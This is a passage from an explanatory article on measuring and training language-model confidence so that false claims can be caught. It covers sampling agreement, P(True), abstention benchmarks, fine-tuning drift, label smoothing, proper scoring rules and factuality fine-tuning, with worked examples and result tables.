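The connection between confidence and truth comes from the way language models learn. During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with "Warsaw" in a share f of the training text. If the model assigns "Warsaw" a probability q, its average penalty is

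−f × log q − (1 − f) × log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = f, so training pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text. If most texts that mention Curie's birthplace correctly name Warsaw, training gives Warsaw most of the probability.

When the text contains little about a subject, a model's errors are often arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Because confabulations vary between samples, disagreement among the answers is a sign that the model lacks the fact.

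Kadavath and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that this works. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The models could also assess their own answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt had no examples, but it was reasonably calibrated when the prompt included 20 solved examples. Most of these tests used models without the further training that makes a chat assistant, and that training can change confidence considerably.

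### When the model is sure and wrong

Training bases a model's confidence on what people have written, which may be false. Suppose a model has learned a common misconception, and 19 of 20 samples agree on the false answer. The confidence is 0.95 and the entropy is 0.20. An editor who keeps every claim above 0.8 would publish this one and delete the true claim about Warsaw, which scored 0.7. Taking 1,000 samples instead of 20 would measure the confidence more precisely, but the answer would still be false. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with such systematic errors.

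A high score means, loosely, that the model "believes" the claim, which is evidence of truth only if the model had good evidence to learn from. A high score can also mislead when facts change after training. If a football club has since replaced its manager, a model without web access may name the former manager in all 20 samples. That confidence would have been justified before the change, and the score doesn't show that the fact is now out of date.

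For obscure people and places, a model's confidence can be too low for true answers and too high for guesses. A model may have seen the right birthplace only once or twice, so the true answer gets a low score and an editor deletes it. The model may also guess a typical answer. If it guesses "Warsaw" for every little-known Polish scientist, its samples agree perfectly even though it has no information about the particular person.

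Some questions have several correct answers. If a model is asked twenty times which Nobel Prize Marie Curie won, it might answer physics ten times and chemistry ten times. Both answers are correct, but each has a confidence of only 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a request to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random is right about three quarters of the time, though its answers rarely agree. The question a program writes for a claim therefore needs to be specific, for example "Which Nobel Prize did Marie Curie win in 1903?"

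Differences in detail can also look like disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The inference model put them in separate groups because the full date implies the year but not the reverse. The program then wrongly reported a likely confabulation.

### Recent results for self-verification

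In May 2026, Phalod compared P(True) with the two scores based on the probabilities of the listed answers. Five small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from two tests. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

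| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

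On the science questions, P(True) was clearly the best score for the first three models. The other two answered only 28 percent of those questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, so they had little knowledge for any confidence score to reflect. On TruthfulQA, the sum was better than P(True) for every model, and it needs no second call. The sum sometimes selects a different answer from the one P(True) assesses, though, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same answers. TinyLlama's 0.363 is worse than chance, because the model gave the wrong answer a higher P(True) than the right one in nearly two thirds of pairs.

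Suppose an editor wants at most 10 percent of the published answers to be wrong. Using Qwen-7B's P(True), the editor could keep 46 percent of the model's answers to the science questions, compared with 33 percent using the sum. On TruthfulQA, the editor could keep fewer than 1 percent of the answers using P(True) and 12 percent using the sum.

This fits the idea that a model can detect an answer it is unsure of but not a misconception it has learned well, though Phalod notes that the tests differ in other ways. The wording of the request also matters. On TruthfulQA, asking Qwen-1.5B to audit its answer raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. In some cases, P(True) improved the ranking but worsened calibration. Phalod's results come from five small models answering multiple-choice questions, not from claims in running text. Today's leading models are far more capable and may judge their own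 answers better.

### Whether a different model should do the scoring

Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to overrate the plausibility of their own answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. One explanation is that a model produces answers it already rates as plausible, so its own errors are the hardest for it to detect. This is a reason to use a different model as the scorer, preferably a stronger one.

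The same researchers also compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer than which ones the other could. This supports having a model check its own text only if the aim is to find gaps in that model's knowledge. An editor wants to know whether the claim is true, and a second model may have the fact that the first one lacks.

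*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains that semantic entropy measures uncertainty under one given model. Total uncertainty also includes uncertainty about which model is right, and resampling a single model can't reveal that part.

As a rough illustration, suppose two models each answer the same question 20 times. The first gives a false answer 19 times and the correct answer once, and the second gives the correct answer 18 times and the same false answer twice. Separately, both look confident, with entropies of 0.20 and 0.33. Together, they give the false answer 21 times and the correct one 19 times, for an entropy of 0.69. The average of the separate entropies is 0.26, and the remaining 0.43 comes from the disagreement between the models.

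The disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong but not which one, so the editor still has to look for evidence. If both models have learned the same misconception, they will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error. This is a risk because companies train their models on much of the same web text. A second model is most useful if it has newer training data or specialist knowledge of the subject.

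### Guessing and declining to answer

A model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for the firm Artificial Analysis. The models answer difficult factual questions without any tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is

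rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

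The rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Readers can use the rate and the net score to estimate a model's results per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect share of correct and incorrect answers |
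|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the most correct answers of the three, but about one in five of its answers was wrong. Argon made very few errors but left about half of the questions without a full answer. Carbon knew more than Argon and guessed more, so a model's error rate doesn't depend only on how much it knows.

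The hallucination rate measures how readily a model abstains. It isn't a calibration score, since the models don't report their confidence. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and answers another 50 with a confidence of 0.3 and gets 15 right. Its calibration error is zero. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100 percent. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.5, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 50, so the rate is 5/55, or 9 percent. Only the confidence threshold for answering has changed. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

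Ji, Yu and colleagues changed the threshold of real models directly. They adjusted the activations that govern how uncertain a model sounds, strengthening them when its answers varied widely. Averaged over three datasets, Llama's refusals rose from 19 to 28 percent of questions, while wrong answers fell from 32 to 26 percent and correct ones from 49 to 46 percent. By the formula above, its hallucination rate fell from 63 to 48 percent, although it had gained no new knowledge. OpenAI's models have moved in a similar direction. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in correct answers.

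A model that describes a table also chooses between stating a fact and abstaining, but its abstentions are less visible because it can just leave the fact out. AA-Omniscience doesn't test this, and a model that declines difficult questions might still add doubtful facts to a biography. An editor can instead set a confidence threshold for keeping each claim, using the earlier rule for weighing harms. The net score in AA-Omniscience gives equal weight to the harm of a false statement and the harm of losing a true one, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The rule assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, which the editor can confirm only by checking a sample of claims against outside evidence.

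## What fine-tuning does to confidence

A confidence threshold is useful only as long as the same score means the same chance that a claim is true. Suppose a publisher finds that claims scoring above 0.8 are nearly always true, then fine-tunes the model on its own match reports so that it writes in the house style. The old threshold may now let through more errors or delete more true additions than before. Other kinds of fine-tuning train the confidence scores themselves and can make them much more accurate, provided someone can supply correct answers to train on.

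### Drift after ordinary fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the effect of ordinary fine-tuning in 216 combinations of six models, three tasks and twelve confidence scores. The tasks were translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about a passage, and school mathematics. The scores used token probabilities, agreement among several outputs, or both.

AUROC needs answers that are either right or wrong, but a translation can be partly right. The study therefore used the prediction-rejection ratio. A program discards outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records the average quality of the rest after each step. The ratio compares the area under the resulting curve with two others:

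PRR = (A_conf − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A_conf is the area when outputs are discarded by confidence score, A_random the area when they are discarded at random, and A_oracle the area when the worst is always discarded first. Suppose four translations have qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Discarding the worst first raises the average quality of the rest from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9, and the mean of these four averages is 0.75. Random discarding leaves it at 0.6. If the confidence score ranks the 0.5 translation below the 0.3 one, the averages are 0.6, 0.63, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.733, so the ratio (A_conf − A_random)/(A_oracle − A_random) is 0.133/0.15 = 0.89. A perfect ranking scores 1, and its reverse scores −1 in this example.

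Fine-tuning lowered the ratio in 112 combinations, 43 of them by a statistically significant amount, and raised it in 104, 47 of them by a statistically significant amount. The study concludes that nobody can predict the direction of the change from the original model.

The even split makes the effect look less predictable than it is. Several of the twelve scores, such as token entropy, rise when a model is less certain, and the study did not reverse their signs. If fine-tuning improves the ranking by token probability, it usually improves the ranking by entropy too, but these improvements appear in the count as one rise and one fall. The table shows only the change in the ratio for average token probability, where a positive number is an improvement.

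| Model | Translation | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | +0.209 | +0.626 | −0.467 |
| Flan-T5 Base | +0.335 | +0.128 | −0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.092 | +0.081 | −0.257 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.117 | +0.574 | −0.292 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.098 | +0.105 | +0.129 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.155 | +0.126 | +0.220 |

The ranking improved in 13 of the 18 cases, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. Whether it improves therefore depends on the task more than the headline result suggests, though an engineer still can't be sure what will happen on a new task. Some of the change also comes from models learning to do the task in the first place. Between the first and last rounds of training, 110 combinations got worse, but only two significantly.

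Token probabilities also tended to rise during training whether or not the outputs improved. Between the first round and the end of training, 51 percent of Llama's answers about passages became more confident and worse, while 12 percent became less confident and better. Before fine-tuning, one model had a confidence of 0.39 in the correct answer that lightning can strike twice in the same place. Afterward, it gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70. The study links such cases to a rise in the probability of outputs that resemble the training examples, even false ones.

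*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found a more consistent effect for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, open models with instruction tuning were more overconfident than the same models without it, whichever instruction dataset developers used. This doesn't conflict with the table above, because the prediction-rejection ratio depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers.

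The remedy that Huang and colleagues tested, label smoothing, changes the training target. Normally the token in the training example has a target probability of 1 and every other token has 0, so the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, the targets become

target for the token in the example = 1 − β + β/K, target for every other token = β/K

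With four options and β = 0.1, the target probabilities are 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others, so the model gains nothing by giving the correct option more than 0.925. Label smoothing reduced calibration error in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 more than the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions. The researchers' explanation is that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident.

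Smoothing makes a model less certain of everything it learns, true or false. If a training example wrongly says that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, "Kraków" gets the same high target probability as the correct city would.

### Why squared error favors the true probability

Training can also target calibration directly. The model states a confidence q in its answer, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. The loss is the Brier score for that one answer, the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 or 0). If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected loss is

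p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the loss is lowest when q = p. For p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.30 at 1.

Statisticians call a penalty a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model gives it confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For p = 0.7, that is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so training would push confidence toward 1 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

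Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so in practice p is the share of correct answers among those the model cannot tell apart. If half of the birthplaces a model gives are correct and it cannot tell which, its best strategy is to state 0.5 for all of them.

### Training on graded answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to predict whether an answer was correct. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the usual prompting methods. When they removed the answer options from MMLU, a classifier on the unchanged model's activations no longer worked well, so they had to adjust the model itself, using a small set of added parameters. Penalizing departures from the original model's predictions cut the calibration error from 29.9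 to 10.8 percent but raised AUROC only from 70.2 to 71.6 percent.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the squared error to the percentage that a model writes. After an answer, the model assigns a probability πᵢ to each whole number i from 0 to 100. With y as the outcome, the loss is

loss = Σ πᵢ × (y − i/100)²

This is the average squared error over the numbers the model might write. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest the true chance of being correct, such as 67 for a chance of two thirds.

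They trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require several steps of reasoning, with one answer per question. They compared the results with the untrained models, with an average over three prompts, and with two earlier training methods, SaySelf and LACIE. SaySelf needed 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions. The table shows averages over five datasets, HotpotQA and four others.

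| Model | Calibration error: untrained | Best alternative | ConfTuner | AUROC: untrained | Best alternative | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.340 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.646 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.368 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.681 |

Qwen remained badly calibrated, even on new HotpotQA questions, where its error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. The derivation identifies the number that minimizes the loss but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Llama's confidence also became only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.57.

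The trained Llama could also score another model's answers. Its confidence in answers by GPT-4o had an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. This is useful to an editor when the model that wrote the text is available only through a company's website.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favors those with a higher reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess costs nothing. They subtracted the squared error:

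reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose a model's reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence q. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating q = p. Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

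The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but with it, training would favor a certainly wrong answer over one with an even chance of being correct. The wrong answer, given with a confidence of 0, would get a reward of 0, while the other would get an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs. For each question, they had removed one, both or neither of the two relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked evidence for the answer. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with the average over six other datasets.

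| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, then a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

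Training with the ordinary reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.37, but apparently only because more of the answers were correct. Accuracy was 0.63, and the fact that the two figures add up to 1 suggests that the model gave a confidence near 100% every time. Its confidence ranked the answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

Changing the reward reduced the model's error more than changing the prompt did. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the squared error in its reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis. On unfamiliar datasets, though, its error was still 0.21, and its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

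### A separate confidence for each claim

A single confidence percentage doesn't help an editor much if a biography contains ten added claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) describe CURE, a system in which the model lists its atomic claims with a confidence for each before writing the final text. The system can then drop every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

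Training starts with example lists of claims and confidences written by Llama 3.1 8B. VeriScore checks each claim against web search results, and a larger model corrects the confidences, setting them above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write relevant claims that a program can check. In the calibration stage, the model learns to prefer a list with corrected confidences over the same list with the original ones. The last stage rewards accurate claims without adjusting the confidences.

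Liu and Wang compared CURE with the original model's token probabilities and with LitCab, an earlier method that adjusts those probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for individual claims in three sets of long answers.

| Method | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| LitCab | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.693 |
| CURE | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

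CURE ranked claims better than the original model on the first two datasets but slightly worse on biographies, where its calibration error was also higher (0.189, compared with 0.124). The researchers point out that the original model's biographies were less accurate and that its confidence was uniformly low. That could explain its better calibration, but uniformly low confidence wouldn't produce its AUROC of 0.69. On biographies, which are similar to the facts added to a description of a person, the extra training made the claims more accurate but did not improve their ranking.

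They also tried combining accuracy and squared error in a single reward, much as Damani and colleagues had done for short answers. About 95 percent of the confidences rose above 0.9. As the share of correct claims grew, high confidence was likely to be rewarded for almost any claim. The reward also applied to a whole list, so differences in reward between lists depended mostly on which claims they contained and hardly at all on how well the confidences matched the claims' correctness. Even with more samples and extra weight on the rarer wrong claims, AUROC on FactBench reached only 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the separate calibration stage.

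### New subjects and new kinds of question

An editor will often use a fine-tuned model on subjects that were not in its training data. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether confidence training carries over to such subjects. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and found the share that matched the most common one. They then looked up how often answers with that much agreement were correct, and trained the model to state this accuracy as its confidence. For example, if answers with 90 percent agreement were correct 60 percent of the time, the model was trained to state a confidence of 0.6.

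The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three datasets together.

| Dataset | Calibration error: before | After | AUROC: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions, new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
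| MetaMedQA (medicine, new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law, new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The ranking improved on all three new subjects. Calibration improved much less than on the familiar ones, and on TruthfulQA it got worse. An editor could therefore use the model to decide which additions to check first, but couldn't trust a confidence of 80 percent in an unfamiliar field without testing the model's calibration there.

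The researchers also asked the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on percentages didn't improve these choices, and training on the choices didn't improve the percentages. This is surprising, since a model with one internal measure of certainty should be able to use it for both tasks. Training on both together improved the percentages on new subjects, raising AUROC by another 0.03 on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, joint training made the choices less accurate than training on the choices alone.

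In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues left out the step that converts agreement into observed accuracy, so GPT-4.1-mini learned to state the raw agreement among its answers as its confidence. Calibration error on the three familiar datasets was 0.31, 0.40 and 0.25, compared with 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 with the step. Overconfidence returned because the model's answers agreed with one another more often than they were correct. AUROC was no worse without the step, so the model's own answers were enough to supply the ranking, and the correctness labels were needed only to set the level of confidence.

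### Where the correct answers come from

All of these methods need an external source to determine which answers are correct. *ConfTuner* correctly states that it needs no confidence labels, but its loss includes y, which records whether an answer matches HotpotQA's reference answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration differs from its other examples because the model can't compute the correctness labels itself.

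Methods that leave the model unchanged have the same requirement. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite answers with words such as "probably" to match a corrected confidence. They make the correction by fitting two numbers, w and b, to answers with known correctness:

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(original confidence) + b)

Here logit converts a probability to log odds, and σ converts the result back.

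A trained confidence score therefore needs no reference when it is used, but it was trained on the same kind of outside evidence that a reference-based check consults, and it can inherit the faults of that evidence. CURE's training labels come from VeriScore, which accepted half of the unsupported claims in the test by Zheng and colleagues. VeriScore also supplied the labels for CURE's evaluation, so the results partly measure how well the model predicts VeriScore's verdicts, and they would not reveal errors that VeriScore makes consistently.

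This dependence matters most for claims without reference answers. A model trained on trivia can state 80 percent confidence in "Aggressive play is not appreciated in football", but nobody can check that figure without a set of similar assumptions marked true or false, and no such set exists. The results on new subjects give little reason to assume that calibration on facts such as birthplaces carries over to claims about reasons.

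### Training on agreement alone

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) offers the best challenge to this conclusion, because its method uses no correctness labels. The model writes two answers to each training question, and a program records only whether they agree. The program then groups answers with similar confidence scores and replaces each score with the share of the group's pairs that agreed. For example, if 100 first answers have token probabilities near 0.9 and 70 of them match their second answers, the new confidence is 0.7. After training, the model needs only one answer per question.

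They tested nine small open models on two mathematics datasets and six of the nine on three question-answering datasets, for 36 combinations of model and dataset. The classifiers in the table predict agreement or correctness from the model's activations.

| Confidence score | Calibration error: all | Mathematics | Question answering | AUROC: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
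| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities adjusted to agreement | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.647 |
| Classifier trained on agreement among five answers | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 new answers | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |
| Classifier trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |

Agreement alone removed most of the calibration error. Labels added little in mathematics but more in question answering, which is closer to checking added facts. The adjusted token probabilities ranked answers no better than the original probabilities. Sampling 100 answers gave a much better ranking than any single-answer method, including the one with labels, but few editors could afford to do this for every claim.

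So a developer can get fairly good calibration without labels, at least on these datasets. Whether it will work elsewhere depends on a gap that the method cannot measure. Let C be the stated confidence, S the probability that a new answer agrees, and Z the outcome, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. For answers with a given C,

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the calibration error at that confidence. Training can shrink the first term on the right, the difference between stated confidence and agreement. The second term is the difference between agreement and truth, and unlabeled data cannot reduce it. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for 100 claims, and its repeated answers agree 90 percent of the time, but half the claims are misconceptions. Then the first term is zero and the calibration error is 0.4.

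Zollo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and none of their five datasets was designed to contain misconceptions. The gap can be large even on ordinary questions. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, calibration errors without labels were 0.25 to 0.40, several times those in the table above. The models, questions and training methods all differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. But in both studies, the researchers needed the correct answers to tell how well agreement matched the truth.

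An editor who trains a model on agreement alone still has to check a sample of additions, as with any confidence score. The sample can be much smaller than a training set. If 40 of 50 additions marked "80 percent" turn out to be true, the actual share is probably within about 11 percentage points of 80. Halving that margin takes a sample of about 200.

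## Training a model on each signal

Checking added claims takes time and money for every text. A developer can instead use the check during training, so that the model writes fewer false claims. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained the same models with both kinds of check. The models wrote biographies and answered medical questions from memory rather than describing tables, but their claims resemble the facts that models add when they describe tables.

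### From scores to preferences

For each prompt, such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", a model writes several texts, ten for a biography and six for a medical question. GPT-3.5 splits each text into atomic claims, which are then scored by either FactTune-FS or FactTune-MC. FactTune-FS uses FActScore, which counts a claim as true if a small verifier finds support for it in Wikipedia. FactTune-MC uses model confidence. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. A text's score is the average over its claims.

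The question has to be unambiguous, as with Curie's two Nobel Prizes. To check "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello", the program should ask "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If it asks "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the answers might split evenly between "cello" and "basketball", and training would then discourage a true claim.

Even when the question is clear, FactTune-MC shares a drawback of semantic entropy, because it gives the same score to a text that says Warsaw as to one that says Kraków. The score is higher for subjects on which the model's answers agree, whatever the text says about them. The problem is worse for yes/no questions, which appear among the medical examples. The largest group always contains at least half of the answers, and 20 answers of "no" would give the claim a perfect score.

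The program then compares the texts for each prompt in pairs and marks the one with the higher score as preferred. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs. The model learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred text y_w and a rejected text y_l,

loss = −log σ(β × log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β × log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

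Here π is the probability of a text under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy made before training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

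Only the order of the scores affects the pairs, so this kind of training needs a signal with good discrimination, but the signal doesn't have to be well calibrated. That may explain why, oddly, the trained model's biographies were more accurate when a program grouped the sampled answers by comparing their words (84.0 percent of claims correct) than when GPT-3.5 grouped them by meaning (79.4 percent). Tian and colleagues suspect that the word comparison always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions, which changes the order of the scores.

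### Fewer errors, and sometimes fewer claims

The table gives the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per text, with the share of correct claims in brackets. "Before" refers to models fine-tuned on the task without any preference for factual texts.

| Model and task | Before | FactTune-FS | FactTune-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.19 and 5.19 (70.1%) | 17.06 and 2.00 (89.5%) | 11.31 and 2.06 (84.6%) |
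| Llama 2, medical answers | 11.75 and 6.75 (63.5%) | 12.53 and 3.47 (78.3%) | 11.41 and 4.80 (70.4%) |
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.78 and 12.16 (56.8%) | 14.81 and 3.75 (81.2%) | 10.59 and 2.94 (78.3%) |
| Llama 1, medical answers | 10.75 and 6.31 (63.0%) | 10.88 and 4.50 (70.7%) | 12.31 and 6.88 (64.2%) |

FactTune-FS increased the number of correct claims and reduced the number of incorrect ones in all four cases. FactTune-MC reduced errors in biographies partly by shortening them. Llama 2's biographies went from 17.4 claims to 13.4, and their errors fell from 5.19 to 2.06. At the old accuracy, the shortening alone would have cut errors to 3.99, which is more than a third of the drop. Llama 1's biographies shrank by almost half, which explains over 60 percent of their drop in errors. On medical answers, Llama 1 wrote more claims after the same training, and its errors rose from 6.31 to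 6.88.

Confidence training doesn't always shorten texts. When Tian and colleagues applied it to the chat version of Llama 2, correct claims per biography rose from 19.03 to 20.91 and errors fell from 6.41 to 4.84.

In one sample, the original Llama 1 model wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while both trained models correctly wrote Aden. Both trained models still made errors. The one trained on confidence dated Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early, and the one trained on Wikipedia support wrote that she was nominated for Best Actress for it, although she directed the film and did not act in it.

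### How fair the comparison was

FActScore was both the training signal for FactTune-FS and the main evaluator of both methods, so FactTune-FS could score higher by learning which false claims FActScore accepts. To test for this, Tian and colleagues had people check Llama 1's texts against Wikipedia. For biographies, the share of correct claims rose by 26 points according to people and 25 according to FActScore. For medical answers, it rose by 18 points according to people and 27 according to FActScore, so about a third of the medical gain measured with FActScore may be specific to that evaluator.

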